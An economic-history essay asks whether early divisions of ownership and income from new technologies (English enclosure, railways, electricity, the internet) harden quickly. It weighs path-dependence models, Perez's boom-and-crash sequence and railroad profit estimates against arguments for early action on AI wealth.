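# How quickly early ownership and income arrangements hardened in past technology transitions

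## The question and how to measure hardening

When a major technology spreads through an economy, some people come to own the machines, networks and land it depends on, and others pay to use them. People in debates about artificial intelligence often claim that this division of the gains settles early and then stays. Those who make the claim usually want governments to act on AI ownership soon. In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, for example, the AI policy researchers Huang and Manning warn that there may be little time to act, because those who control an AI economy could block any later sharing of its wealth.

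The claim that early divisions of ownership and income settle quickly and then last has two parts, and either can be false while the other is true. A division might take fifty years to settle and then last for centuries, or it might settle in ten and fall apart in thirty. The argument for acting quickly also assumes that changing the division is much easier early than late, though its supporters often don't say so. If a government could change it just as easily in year forty, the fact that a bad division lasts would be a reason to fix it at some point, but no reason to rush.

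The usual historical examples are English enclosure, the railways, electrification and the internet.

### Terms

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) gives the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors as examples. A steam engine drove a factory's machines through belts and shafts, so the machines had to stand near the engine. Electric motors let managers put each machine wherever the work needed it, and factories gained from the new layouts as well as from cheaper power. Motors supplied less than 5 percent of the horsepower in American manufacturing at the start of the twentieth century and more than 80 percent by 1930.

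Railways are a borderline case because they have only one use. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey count single-use technologies as general purpose if most of the economy uses them, and they name the railway as an example. That seems right for a question about ownership, which does not depend on how many uses a technology has. According to Esposito and Zhang's *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), AI meets even the original definition.

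A distributional arrangement is the set of rules and holdings that determine who owns a resource, who receives the income from it, and on what terms others may use it. An arrangement hardens as it becomes expensive or politically difficult to change. A critical window is a limited early period in which people can change an arrangement far more easily than they can afterwards. A reversal is a later change that undoes most of an early arrangement. A sale from one monopolist to another does not count as a reversal.

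The critical window is closely related to what political scientists call a critical juncture. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define it as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect the outcome than before or after. "Relatively short" means short compared with what follows, so a decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome observed a century later, but hardly for one observed the next year.

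Their account contains two warnings for anyone who applies the idea to technology. First, a period can be critical for one institution and not for another, so people could have settled who owned the electric wires without settling what customers paid in the same years. Second, a market can harden gradually. If the largest firm's cost advantage grows a little every year until its rivals give up, the market becomes a monopoly even though no single early decision mattered far more than usual. Someone looking back could easily conclude, wrongly, that there had been a critical early period.

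### Four things that can harden

An arrangement has at least four parts that can harden separately: which people or firms are the owners (the "holders"), how concentrated ownership is (the "structure"), the terms on which everyone else gets access, and how the income is split.

Suppose the Hart family builds the only water mill in a valley, keeps a tenth of every farmer's flour and turns away farmers it dislikes. After twenty years the Harts sell the mill to a brewer from the next town, so the owner changes but one owner still has the only mill. Ten years later the parish requires the brewer, who still owns the mill, to grind for everyone at the same toll. The mill is now something like a common carrier, a business legally bound to serve all customers on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Later still the parish taxes away half the toll and spends it on a school. In year forty, ownership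 is as concentrated as it was at the start, but the owner, the terms of access and the division of income have all changed. Two historians could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the original arrangement survived, because they could be measuring different parts of it.

Income can also shift without a new owner or a new law about the property. In the early decades of Britain's industrial revolution, real wages stagnated while output per worker rose, and wages began to keep pace with productivity only after the mid-nineteenth century (Kishtainy 2025, *A New Industrial Revolution?*, using data from the economic historian Robert Allen).

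### The four cases and their dates

Unlike the other cases, English enclosure was a change in property rights, not a technology. It belongs in the comparison because people cite it in arguments about AI. Before enclosure, farmers in much of England owned strips scattered across large open fields and shared rights over common pasture and meadow. An enclosure act could divide a whole parish, a local unit that usually coincided with a village, into consolidated private farms. In *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, the astronomer Williams (2026) argues that AI lets companies enclose the shared stock of scientific writing as landowners enclosed the commons. Williams also grants that information is unlike pasture, because one person's use leaves it intact for everyone else and keeping people out is expensive. Enclosure is therefore decent evidence on how long a new division of ownership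 lasts, but much weaker evidence on how people share the gains from an invention.

In outline, the four arrangements took shape as follows.

- **Enclosure, 1750s to 1820s.** Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, count 5,383 enclosure acts and study the years from 1750 to 1830. Enclosing a whole parish had once required every landowner's consent, but under the parliamentary procedure the owners of three-quarters of the land by value could carry it.
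- **Railways, 1830s to 1860s.** Britain's Parliament authorised private companies line by line, while the US government gave companies land as well. Railroads could sell that land in tracts of any size, at a time when a homesteading family often received about 160 acres, as the University of Maryland's *UMD Economist Finds Land Policy Stretching Back to the American Frontier* explains.
- **Electricity, 1880s to 1920s.** Edison's Pearl Street station opened in New York in 1882. By the 1920s investor-owned utilities, private suppliers with local monopolies and regulated prices, dominated the American industry, and holding companies, whose main business is owning controlling shares in other companies, controlled many of them.
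- **The internet, 1990s and 2000s.** The US government handed the network's backbone to private carriers by 1995. The large search, shopping and social platforms established themselves over the following decade or so.

Other scholars would move some of these dates. Bekar and colleagues point out that the start and end of any general-purpose technology are somewhat arbitrary. For electricity, Esposito and Zhang put the breakthrough at 1879–82 and the first usable product at 1896, while Jovanovic and Rousseau's *General Purpose Technologies* dates the whole electrification era from 1894 to 1930. Steam is even harder to date. Kishtainy cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that its productivity gains came only after 1830, decades after the first factories used it. An arrangement that formed long after an invention can therefore still be early relative to the invention's economic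 effects.

A more serious difficulty is that none of these settling periods is obviously short. Electricity's took about forty years. Enclosure by act of Parliament took about eighty, and enclosure by other means began long before and continued long after. In 1750, according to a Hoover Institution essay on Heldring and colleagues' work, more than a third of English parishes had land that nobody held as private property in the modern sense, and NBER's *Enclosure of Rural England Boosted Productivity and Inequality* (2022) puts the completion of private, consolidated ownership at about 1900. Whether a critical window existed depends a good deal on whether the question is about England as a whole, where the change looks gradual, or a single parish, where one act redrew the map.

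### Measuring how long an arrangement lasts

Historians can follow an arrangement by describing it at successive dates. Economists who study persistence usually compare places that began with different arrangements for reasons unrelated to the quality of the places. *Land Concentration and Long-Run Development in the Frontier United States* (Smith 2026) relies on a checkerboard formula for allocating land on the American frontier. *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier and the Coase Theorem* (Bleakley and Ferrie 2012) uses the fact that Georgia opened its frontier in waves, with parcels of different sizes. The comparison is essential because, if farms are getting larger everywhere, a researcher who looks only at places that began with large farms will credit the first allocation with a change that would have happened anyway.

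Suppose that in one group of counties the largest owners start with 40 percentage points more of the land than in another group. A century later the gap is 10 points. The share of the early effect that remains, s, is 10 ÷ 40, or a quarter. If decay is steady, meaning that the effect loses the same fraction of its current size every year, then after t years

s = (½)^(t ÷ half-life)

where the half-life is the time the effect takes to fall by half. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

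half-life = t × ln 2 ÷ (−ln s)

With t = 100 and s = 0.25, ln 2 is 0.693 and −ln 0.25 is 1.386, so the half-life is 50 years. Half the effect is gone after 50 years, and half of the remainder after another 50, leaving a quarter. Smith finds 23 to 64 percent of early effects left after about 150 years, which implies half-lives of roughly 70 to 230 years.

The half-life formula works badly on recent transitions. The internet, for example, has only about thirty years of history since its commercial opening. Over that period, the half-life is 128 years if 85 percent of an early effect remains and 405 years if 95 percent remains. No one can measure the early internet's effect on ownership to within ten percentage points, so a half-life for it would be close to meaningless.

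An arrangement's effects may also fade unevenly. Political arrangements often stay intact for decades and then end with a single law. An arrangement that kept its full effect for 99 years and lost three-quarters of it in the hundredth would get the same 50-year half-life as the counties above, even though nothing had faded by year 50. So would one that lost three-quarters of its effect in its first decade and kept the rest indefinitely. These histories call for very different policies, because in the second case waiting ten years would have removed most of the effect.

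Effects can also lie dormant or change sign. The political-economy blog Broadstreet's *Time-varying persistence* gathers several examples. During the Greek debt crisis, German car sales in Greece fell disproportionately in areas where the German army had massacred civilians in the Second World War. The same comparison had shown no sign of anti-German feeling before the crisis, so a researcher who looked only at those earlier years would have concluded that the effect was gone. There was a reversal among former European colonies, where those with the densest populations in 1500 had the lowest incomes per head in the late twentieth century. When an effect changes sign, s is negative and the formula gives no result.

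In *Persistence*, a survey of this literature, the economist Voth concludes that long-run persistence is real, despite problems of misattribution and selective reporting. Voth also concludes that research should now turn to the conditions under which persistence breaks down. Those conditions matter more than an average rate of decay to anyone deciding when to act on AI.

A half-life measures how long an arrangement lasted, but the argument for early action also depends on how hard it became to change. An arrangement can last a century simply because nobody objected to it, so duration alone doesn't show whether it hardened. Attempts to change it provide better evidence, including who tried, how long after the arrangement settled, how difficult the attempt was and whether it worked. An arrangement that survived three determined attempts to change it has hardened.

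### Few cases, and dramatic ones

There are few general-purpose technologies to learn from. Bekar and colleagues write that some scholars recognise only two or three since the industrial revolution, while others, including themselves, accept a much longer list. Without enclosure, the comparison rests on three technologies, mostly in Britain and the United States. If early arrangements hardened only half the time, three independent cases would still all show hardening by chance one time in eight.

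The cases are not independent either. Electricity helped make the computer possible, and the computer helped make the internet possible. Some American states regulated electric utilities through commissions they had first created for railroads. Similar outcomes in two cases may therefore partly reflect legislators copying an earlier decision.

The other limit is selection bias. People remember enclosure and the railway barons because the stories are dramatic. Bekar and colleagues count lasers as a general-purpose technology, with uses from astronomy to shops and hospitals. But lasers fitted into the existing economy without much disruption and do not feature in arguments about who will own AI. Capoccia and Kelemen make the same complaint about political history. They argue that scholars tend to start from a big change and trace it backwards, which biases any comparison because it leaves out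 the moments when change was possible but did not happen.

It is hard to be sure which way the standard examples are biased, because famous monopolies and famous break-ups are both memorable. The examples probably understate gradual change, though, because they leave out arrangements that people revised a little at a time, without a crisis or a villain.

Comparisons within a single case help with part of this. Heldring and colleagues study about 3,641 parishes, 1,163 of them enclosed by act of Parliament, which is enough to learn a good deal about the effects of enclosure. But those parishes shared the same Parliament and property law, so adding more would make the estimate for England more precise without adding a second case.

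## The view that early arrangements soon become permanent

A common plan for sharing the gains from AI is to let companies build it, then tax the winners and pay everyone else an income. Huang and Manning think this plan comes too late. Huang studies AI's effects on society at the AI company Anthropic, and Manning is a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They argue that a government will need redistribution most after AI has made a few owners extremely rich, and that by then those owners may be powerful enough to avoid serious taxation. They also expect ordinary citizens to have lost leverage, because businesses that no longer need many workers have less reason to compromise with them, and a state that no longer depends on taxing wages has less reason to listen to them. Rapid adoption makes this worse, because inequality can set in as fast as the technology spreads.

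Huang and Manning therefore favour predistribution, which means spreading assets, skills and access before people earn their incomes. Their suggestions include training, access to computing power and public wealth funds. They think that even a modest early investment can shift more power than redistribution could later. They are cautious about timing, writing that the window "may be slim, and it may be now". Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a harsher tail risk, in which elites who no longer need workers dismantle public education and other twentieth-century reforms.

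### The precedents

Huang and Manning say the robber barons, the industrialists who dominated American oil, steel and railways in the late nineteenth century, used concentrated wealth to reshape the rules. They also contrast how Britain handled new wealth in its industrial revolution with how Norway handled its oil wealth. In Britain, factory owners kept the gains from mechanised looms, and the government responded to protests with bullets and workhouses. Norway asserted its rights over North Sea oil after Esso struck it in 1967, and it now taxes oil at 78 percent and saves the proceeds in a national fund. Their main example of successful predistribution is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans education, housing and business loans.

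These are all examples of good or bad distribution, but only some are evidence about timing, namely those that show what happened when people tried to change the arrangements late.

The robber barons come closest to supporting this view, because their wealth is said to have let them block reform. They did delay it, but the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, and a constitutional amendment allowed a federal income tax in 1913. The case of the factory owners is good evidence that an early division of income can be brutal and last for decades, but weak evidence that it becomes permanent, because wages eventually began to keep pace with productivity.

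Norway's experience supports acting early on ownership. It is less clear evidence for acting early on taxes, because Norway added its special petroleum tax only in 1975, years after it had licensed the oil companies, and first paid money into its oil fund in 1996. The GI Bill is arguably evidence that assets can still be spread widely later. Congress passed it in 1944, long after the great industrial fortunes had formed, though it took a world war to create the political will.

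None of the four cases compares an early attempt at change with a late one. Better support for the view comes from mechanisms that would make change harder every year.

### Increasing returns

A technology has increasing returns when it becomes more useful as more people adopt it. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models two new technologies, A and B, that compete to replace an old one. People choose between them one by one, in random order, as their old machines wear out. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B.

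Suppose people choose between two technologies, A and B. Each person's favourite is worth an extra £8 to them, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds £1 to its value. While A and B have similar numbers of adopters, everyone picks their favourite. Once A leads by more than eight adopters, even people who prefer B choose A, so the lead grows with every choice from then on. When A is nine ahead, a subsidy of just over £1 would persuade the next person who prefers B to choose it. When A is 108 ahead, the subsidy has to exceed £100. This is a simple example of a critical window, since a policy that would have worked early no longer works later.

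The political scientist Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, lists four sources of increasing returns that Arthur identified in later work:

- High set-up costs, which a firm can spread over more output as it grows.
- Learning, because people get better at using and improving what they already have.
- Coordination, as when garages and fuel stations spring up to serve the most common type of car.
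- Expectations, because people who think a technology will win adopt it, which helps it win.

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis object that markets rarely get stuck with an inferior technology, because investors can profit by backing the better one. Pierson accepts that this argument applies to some extent in markets but says it applies much less in politics. It applies even less to the division of gains, because investors have little to gain from spreading ownership more evenly.

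A different limitation seems more serious to me as a matter of logic than any dispute about typewriter keyboards.

Arthur assumed that nobody owned the competing technologies, so anyone could use them and no firm could set their price. He noted that patented techniques did not fit this assumption. His model therefore explains how one technology drives out another, but not who collects the income.

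This argument extends to ownership only if a firm controls the winning technology. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* page gives Google's victory over Yahoo and Facebook's over Myspace as examples of a company getting ahead and locking in a market. But Myspace was much larger than Facebook in the mid-2000s, so an early lead can be too small, or the feedback too weak, to lock in a market.

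The economist Alfred Marshall had already worked out that when several firms have increasing returns, meaning that their costs fall as they grow, the one that "first gets a good start" eventually prevails. Falling costs therefore lead to a monopoly, and early luck determines which firm holds it. A government that had helped a different firm at the start would probably have ended up with a different monopolist.

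### Arthur's urn

Arthur's best-known illustration of early influence is a Pólya urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats the process.

In *History Matters*, if k of the first r draws were red, the next draw is red with probability (k + 1) ÷ (r + 2). This probability, which is also the red share, starts at 1/2. It rises to 2/3 if the first draw is red and falls to 1/3 if it is not.

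Before the hundredth draw, the urn holds 101 balls. If R of them are red, adding another red ball raises the red share from R/101 to (R + 1)/102, an increase of (101 − R)/10,302. Since R is at least 1, the increase is at most 100/10,302, or just under one percentage point. A blue draw can lower the red share by at most the same amount.

The table takes three moments at which exactly two-thirds of the balls are red.

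| Draws so far | Red balls | All balls | Red share if the next draw is blue | Chance that blue is ahead in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 8 | 12 | 62% | 11% |
| 100 | 68 | 102 | 66% | under 0.1% |

Red has the same lead in each row, but blue is much less likely to overtake it in the last. After the first draw, blue still has a one-in-four chance of overtaking, so early draws influence the outcome but don't decide it.

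The urn also does not usually produce a monopoly. Every final share is equally likely, so red ends up with more than 90 percent in only one run out of ten. Monopoly requires stronger feedback. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) reviews a general version in which the chance of adding a colour can be any function of its current share. If the leading colour's chance is always greater than its share, the urn drifts towards a single colour. *A Diagnostic for Lock-in* (Kattuman and Lewis, 2007) uses an urn to calculate how much stronger the feedback must be for a firm with a smaller initial share to reach a given level of dominance.

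### Political feedback

Political feedback can entrench owners who have no advantage in cost or quality. For example, owners in a new industry might win a small tax concession, spend part of the savings on lobbying, and then win a larger one. Pierson argues that people with authority can use it to change the rules and gain more, so small early differences in power widen.

Pierson, drawing on John Gaventa's study of an Appalachian valley, describes how open disputes can also end because the weaker side expects to lose and stops trying. A lack of attempted reforms may therefore mean that people have given up, not that they are content.

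Pierson gives several reasons why political arrangements are harder to reverse than commercial ones. Competition takes customers from badly run companies but rarely threatens badly designed laws. Reform hurts politicians now, while the benefits often go to their successors. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to spend political capital on the long-term finances of Social Security, which he called "some other guy's problem". Legislators may also make their own laws hard to repeal because they expect their opponents to win a later election.

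As evidence of persistence, Pierson cites the sociologist Theda Skocpol's count of American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1 percent of the population. Of 58 such groups since the 1830s, 26 were still above that threshold in the late 1990s. That is impressive durability over a period of enormous social change, but more than half of the groups had fallen below the threshold. Many of those remained large.

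### Investments built around existing rights

An arrangement can also harden because ordinary people plan their lives around it. During the Second World War the US government limited wage increases but let employers add benefits, so firms competing for scarce workers offered health insurance. Workers came to expect it, and a health-care system grew around employers. The wage controls ended soon after the war, but employer insurance stayed. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, takes this history from the political scientist Jacob Hacker and argues that "increasing returns" is too simple a description, because the growth of employer insurance also made individual insurance less workable, which helped keep people in employer plans.

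People who defend such an arrangement need not be rich or have gained from it at the start. A reform aimed at the original owners of an industry may hurt its employees, its suppliers and the pension funds that bought its shares.

### The rising price of compensation

Suppose the valley's only mill cost the Harts £500 to build and brings in £100 a year in tolls. If the parish had insisted on half the tolls before construction, the Harts would still have earned 10 percent a year on their money and would probably have built the mill.

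Twenty years later, the brewer accepts a 5 percent return and pays £2,000 for the right to collect £100 a year. If the parish now halves the toll, the mill's value falls to £1,000. The brewer bears that loss, while the Harts keep their windfall. The parish must either compensate the brewer or justify taking £1,000 from someone who paid the full price.

Buying early is not necessarily a bargain. If ten firms are competing and only one will succeed, each may be worth about a tenth of the eventual winner, but a government would have to buy all ten to be sure of owning the winner. Governments save money by setting conditions before anyone has paid for the right to be free of them. Whether to compensate owners is also a legal and political choice. Governments often reduce the value of property through taxes or price controls without paying the owners anything.

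### From "early choices matter most" to "later change is impossible"

All four mechanisms make later change harder, but none makes it impossible, and the theorists do not claim otherwise. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concludes that standard taxes and subsidies cannot easily change the outcome, which leaves open whether larger interventions could.

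In Arthur's example, drivers on an island may use either side of the road, but once enough of them keep to one side, a modest payment would not persuade any one driver to switch. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that in Europe political decisions often determined which side people used. An official rule put Parisian traffic on the right in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the practice. Governments can also reverse such a choice, as Sweden did when it moved its traffic from the left to the right overnight in 1967.

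Pierson accepts that governments can sometimes force a jump of this kind, and cites Britain's adoption of metric units. He thinks such cases are modest because the cost of switching was low and the main difficulty was getting everyone to move together. That seems right, and it suggests that ownership is harder to change. The owners of a profitable network, unlike drivers told to switch sides of the road, have a great deal to lose and will fight to keep it.

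The urn model likewise supports the claim that early arrangements become hard to change, but not that change becomes impossible, because its results depend on several assumptions. Balls never leave, each draw adds exactly one ball, and, most importantly, nobody resets the mixture from outside. In an economy, a war, a depression, a new technology or a law can reset the distribution of ownership and income.

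To restore an even split in the table's three urns, someone outside would have to add one blue ball after the first draw, four after the tenth and 34 after the hundredth. Each time, that is a third of the balls already in the urn. A late correction is therefore large compared with a single draw, but no larger relative to the urn than an early one. Whether a society can make such a correction depends on whether the people who want change have gained resources as the economy grew. Huang and Manning fear that they will not have, because the owners will control those resources.

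Page also points out that the odds on the urn's next draw depend only on its current mixture, not on the order of earlier draws. Three red draws followed by a blue one leave the same mixture as a blue draw followed by three reds. A large enough late intervention would therefore give the urn the same odds from then on as a different set of early draws.

The assumption that every draw adds one ball also matters. If each draw instead added a tenth of the urn's current contents, a blue draw would cut red's share from 67 to 61 percent, whether it was the first draw or the hundredth. A fast-growing technology may be closer to this version, since most of the investment in it is still to come.

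Pierson argues that change continues within limits until something erodes or overwhelms the mechanisms that sustain an arrangement. He does not claim that society freezes permanently, an idea he considers not credible. He quotes the economic historian Douglass North, who wrote that path dependence "is not a story of inevitability".

Huang and Manning's conclusion that redistribution will come too late also depends on the claim that owners' power will grow faster than other people's ability to resist it. That might happen, but concentration can also provoke opposition. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios of gradual human disempowerment by AI for leaving out this kind of negative feedback. The economist Carlota Perez goes further and expects societies to rewrite the rules partway through each technological revolution.

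### Recognising a critical juncture in time

The argument for acting early also depends on people being able to tell when a window is open. Scholars of critical junctures have found this difficult even decades later.

In 1991, the political scientists Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier published a book on how eight Latin American countries brought organised labour into politics, a process that began in 1921 on average. Boas (2017) writes in *Potential Mistakes, Plausible Options* that they would have got the outcome fundamentally wrong in most of the countries if they had judged it in the 1940s or 1950s.

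Something similar happened with the free-market reforms that followed Latin America's debt crisis of 1982. In 2002, two decades after the crisis, the political scientist Kenneth Roberts argued that the reforms had pushed party competition back towards personalities and patronage. Boas considers this an accurate description of the time, but left-wing parties then won power across much of the region. In *Pitfalls and Opportunities*, Roberts (2017) says that the countries' different paths became fully identifiable only in hindsight, after these reactions had played out. Some party systems never settled into a stable pattern.

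David Collier and Gerardo Munck's *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* counts a juncture as critical only if it left an identifiable legacy. Every critical juncture therefore has lasting effects by definition, so a list of them cannot show how often early choices last.

Supporters of early action can reply that they don't need certainty, because acting now is a reasonable precaution if the chance to shape these arrangements might soon end and missing it would do great harm. Boas also thinks scholars can check some things without waiting, such as whether a change is abrupt and whether it differs between countries.

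The insurance argument is good when the early policy is cheap and easy to undo. But the four mechanisms apply to government policies as much as to private fortunes. An early scheme for sharing AI profits would acquire managers, beneficiaries and contractors, who would defend it even if the profits arose somewhere its designers had not expected. People who are more confident that early arrangements harden should therefore worry more about choosing the wrong one.

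## The views that early arrangements are revised later or matter less than they seem

Scholars who doubt that early arrangements become permanent have two different reasons. Some think societies revise the division of gains later, often after decades and a crisis. Others think ownership may well stay concentrated, but most of the gains go to the people who use the technology. The two views are compatible but lead to different advice. If societies revise arrangements later, a government that misses the early years should prepare for the next chance to change them. If most of the gains go to users anyway, it should worry less about who owns the technology and more about what the owners charge.

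### Perez's sequence of boom, crash and golden age

Carlota Perez, an economist who studies how technologies spread, gives the most developed account of later revision. In *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages*, Perez (2012) counts five technological revolutions since 1771. Each is a cluster of related technologies, such as cheap oil, the car and the assembly line, and each spreads in two halves.

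During the first half, installation, investors put large sums into the new industries and their infrastructure for two or three decades. Governments mostly don't intervene, a financial bubble grows and income inequality widens. In the recession after the bubble bursts, which Perez calls the turning point, governments can write new rules. If the rules are good, the second half, deployment, brings two or three decades in which the technology spreads through the rest of the economy and more people share in the gains. Perez calls these periods golden ages.

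The table gives Perez's dates, along with the number of years between the start of each revolution and the end of the recession.

| Revolution | Start | Recession after the crash | Years from start to end of recession | Golden age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories, water power and canals | 1771 | 1793–97 | 26 | Great British leap |
| Steam and railways | 1829 | 1848–50 | 21 | Victorian boom |
| Steel and heavy engineering | 1875 | 1890–95 | 20 | Belle Époque, US Progressive Era |
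| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908 | 1929–43 in the US | 35 | Post-war boom |
| Computing and telecoms | 1971 | 2007 onwards | Unfinished | None yet |

Going by these dates, the second opportunity came 20 to 35 years after a revolution began, so a worker who was 25 at the start would have been 45 to 60 when conditions improved.

Perez thinks a crash helps reformers because it exposes a good deal of fraud and shows how unevenly the gains of the boom were shared. The people left behind then press politicians for change, while those who did well defend what they have. By then the bubble has also funded the new infrastructure. In slides for the United Nations, Perez (2011) points out that infrastructure needs all its money up front and earns revenue only later, so investors fund it in the hope of quick capital gains. Once it is built, the economy can use it without another bubble.

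A crash can also make it cheaper to compensate owners. In the valley with a single mill, the brewer paid £2,000 for tolls of £100 a year, so halving the toll would have cost the brewer £1,000. Suppose a panic follows and investors will buy the mill only if it returns 12.5 percent a year, so its price falls to £800. The parish could now buy the whole mill for less than it would earlier have paid in compensation for half the toll. But it would have to find the £800 during a recession, when parishes have least to spend.

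The best evidence for Perez's sequence is American income data. The richest tenth of taxpayers received nearly half of all income shortly before the crashes of 1929 and 2007, but about a third in the 1950s and 1960s. The fall from the 1920s level came more than three decades after Ford introduced the Model T.

Perez does not think a crash automatically leads to good reforms. Mass production served Keynesian democracies, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union alike. In Lebdioui's *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (2025), she says that after the crashes of 2000 and 2008 financiers got "free money to continue the casino" and income gaps kept widening.

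Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, takes the unusual view that AI is part of a computing revolution still in the middle of its spread. She compares it to plastics, which arrived midway through the mass-production revolution. If that is right, the revolution's early years are long gone, and now is a good time to act because it is the second opportunity. That is nearly the opposite of Huang and Manning's reason for acting now.

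### Routes to revision

A crash rarely changes the rules by itself. There are at least five routes to revision, and they often work together.

Financial collapse takes wealth and influence from existing owners. Samuel Insull's American electricity empire collapsed in 1932, costing investors more than $2 billion, as the Princeton technology-policy lawyer Kshirsagar recounts in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. Three years later, Congress passed a law to break up utility holding companies.

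Wider voting rights give people without property a say over taxes, labour law and public services. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites who feared revolution extended the vote because nobody would have believed a promise to share wealth. Elites could break that promise once the unrest died down, but votes are hard to take back. Britain's reform of 1867 nearly doubled the electorate at roughly the time when wages began to keep pace with productivity, though the timing alone doesn't show that voters caused the change. Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson later found, in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (2013), that democracy raised tax revenue as a share of GDP but did not reliably reduce inequality.

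War can make owners accept terms they would otherwise reject. Perez thinks that resistance to the New Deal, President Roosevelt's reforms of the 1930s, prolonged the Depression, and that the full welfare state became acceptable only after business and government had worked together in the Second World War. The historian Walter Scheidel attributes much more of the fall in income inequality to war itself than the economist Daniel Waldenström does.

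Regulation can change prices and access while the owners keep their property, as it eventually did for American railroads and electric utilities.

Finally, a newer technology can make an old asset less valuable without anyone confronting its owner. If small steam engines let farmers grind their own grain, the brewer's mill loses most of its value whatever the parish decides. Perez gives the example of electricity, which threatened coal and the steam engine from the late nineteenth century. Synthetic materials later replaced natural ones and ruined the economies of several countries that exported them. But the new technology's owners may be just as dominant as the old ones, in which case one monopoly has only replaced another.

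Governments can use only some of the five routes at will. They can regulate at any time, at least in principle, and they can subsidise a rival technology, but no sensible government would start a war or a depression to correct the ownership of an industry. If most past revisions depended on such disasters, they offer limited reassurance.

### Did Perez fit the sequence to the events?

The main objection to Perez's sequence is that she divided each revolution into stages after she knew how it turned out. With only five cases and flexible dates, a scholar could fit many histories of booms and crashes into the same pattern. *Technological Revolutions* (Perez and Murray Leach, 2022) surveys a further disagreement among scholars about which revolutions to count.

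Perez has changed some of her dates. According to the technology newsletter Stratechery, the introduction to her 2002 book treated the dot-com crash as the turning point of the computing revolution. But in 2019, Perez compared the present to the 1930s and said that computing had produced two frenzies and no golden age. In The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025), she still expected a crash, saying "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash." Her 2012 article places the Belle Époque after the recession of 1890–95, but in Lebdioui's interview she dates it from 1871, four years before the start of the revolution that supposedly produced it.

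British real wages were stagnating in the first decades of the nineteenth century, which Perez includes in a golden age she calls the "great British leap." Her 2012 article gives income figures for only one reversal, the fall in American inequality after 1929, so the evidence that deployment spreads income comes mainly from one country and one period, which included a world war.

Perez can reasonably reply that the dates should vary because politics determines how long each stage lasts. But then a government cannot use the sequence to predict when its second opportunity will come, or whether it will.

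A crash can also concentrate ownership, because people who still have cash can buy out those who don't. American railroads consolidated after the Panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's rail mileage. Congress passed a law to regulate the railroads in 1887, but according to Kshirsagar it had little effect for nearly two decades. Financiers therefore had about thirty years after the crash to consolidate the railroads before the government effectively constrained them. Large telecoms companies similarly absorbed bankrupt rivals after 2000.

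### Owners who could not collect most of the gains

Kshirsagar accepts that ownership of American railroads, electricity and telecoms became concentrated and stayed that way, but argues that customers still received most of the benefits.

An Iowa farmer who sent grain to Chicago by rail could reach a large market, which made it worthwhile to specialise and buy machinery. The farm became more productive, but the railroad could charge only for carrying the grain. A factory that rearranged its machines around electric motors paid by the kilowatt-hour, however ingenious its products were. A new web company paid the same rates for bandwidth as an established business.

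According to Kshirsagar, three things held the owners back. They charged for use rather than taking a share of their customers' income. They could see little of what customers did with the service. They would have struggled to enter their customers' trades, since running a railroad, for example, does little to prepare a company for farming.

The way owners charge greatly affects how much they gain from later improvements. When the Harts ran the mill, they took a tenth of every farmer's flour. If the farmers had switched to a better wheat worth twice as much, the Harts' income would have doubled. With a flat charge of a penny a sack, the farmers would have kept the whole gain.

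Real railroads fell somewhere between the two. They commonly charged more per ton for valuable goods than for cheap ones, so they collected some of what their customers could afford to pay. Kshirsagar also attributes much of the owners' restraint to regulation. If regulation was the main cause, the railroads are partly an example of revision, since users gained because governments had changed the terms. The best test is how much the owners collected before regulation took effect.

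### How much the owners kept

*Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) estimates how much of the value created by American railroads went to the railroad companies. It uses census records of manufacturing in each county in 1860, 1870 and 1880, and measures each county's access to markets by how cheaply it could trade with other counties as the network spread. The paper defines productivity as the value of a county's output minus the cost of its inputs. An improvement in market access that was one standard deviation larger raised a county's productivity by 20 percent.

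They find much larger gains than earlier economists did because they count more than the savings on transport. Suppose a workshop spends $80 on materials, labour and capital to make goods worth $100, which is about the average ratio in the census data. If the railroad brings enough new customers for the workshop to double in size, the economy gains an extra $20 on top of the savings on transport.

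Hornbeck and Rotemberg then used a model to remove the railroads from the America of 1890. In their main version, fewer people would have settled in the United States, and those who did would have been as well off as before. National productivity would have been 26.7 percent lower, a loss of about $3.2 billion a year. The railroads earned about $285 million that year for their shareholders and lenders, and higher farmland values added about $414 million a year. The railroads' share of the total gain, in millions of dollars, was therefore

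285 ÷ (285 + 414 + 3,204) ≈ 7 percent

The network had cost about $8.1 billion, so its owners earned about 3.5 percent a year on an investment that returned 48 percent to the economy as a whole.

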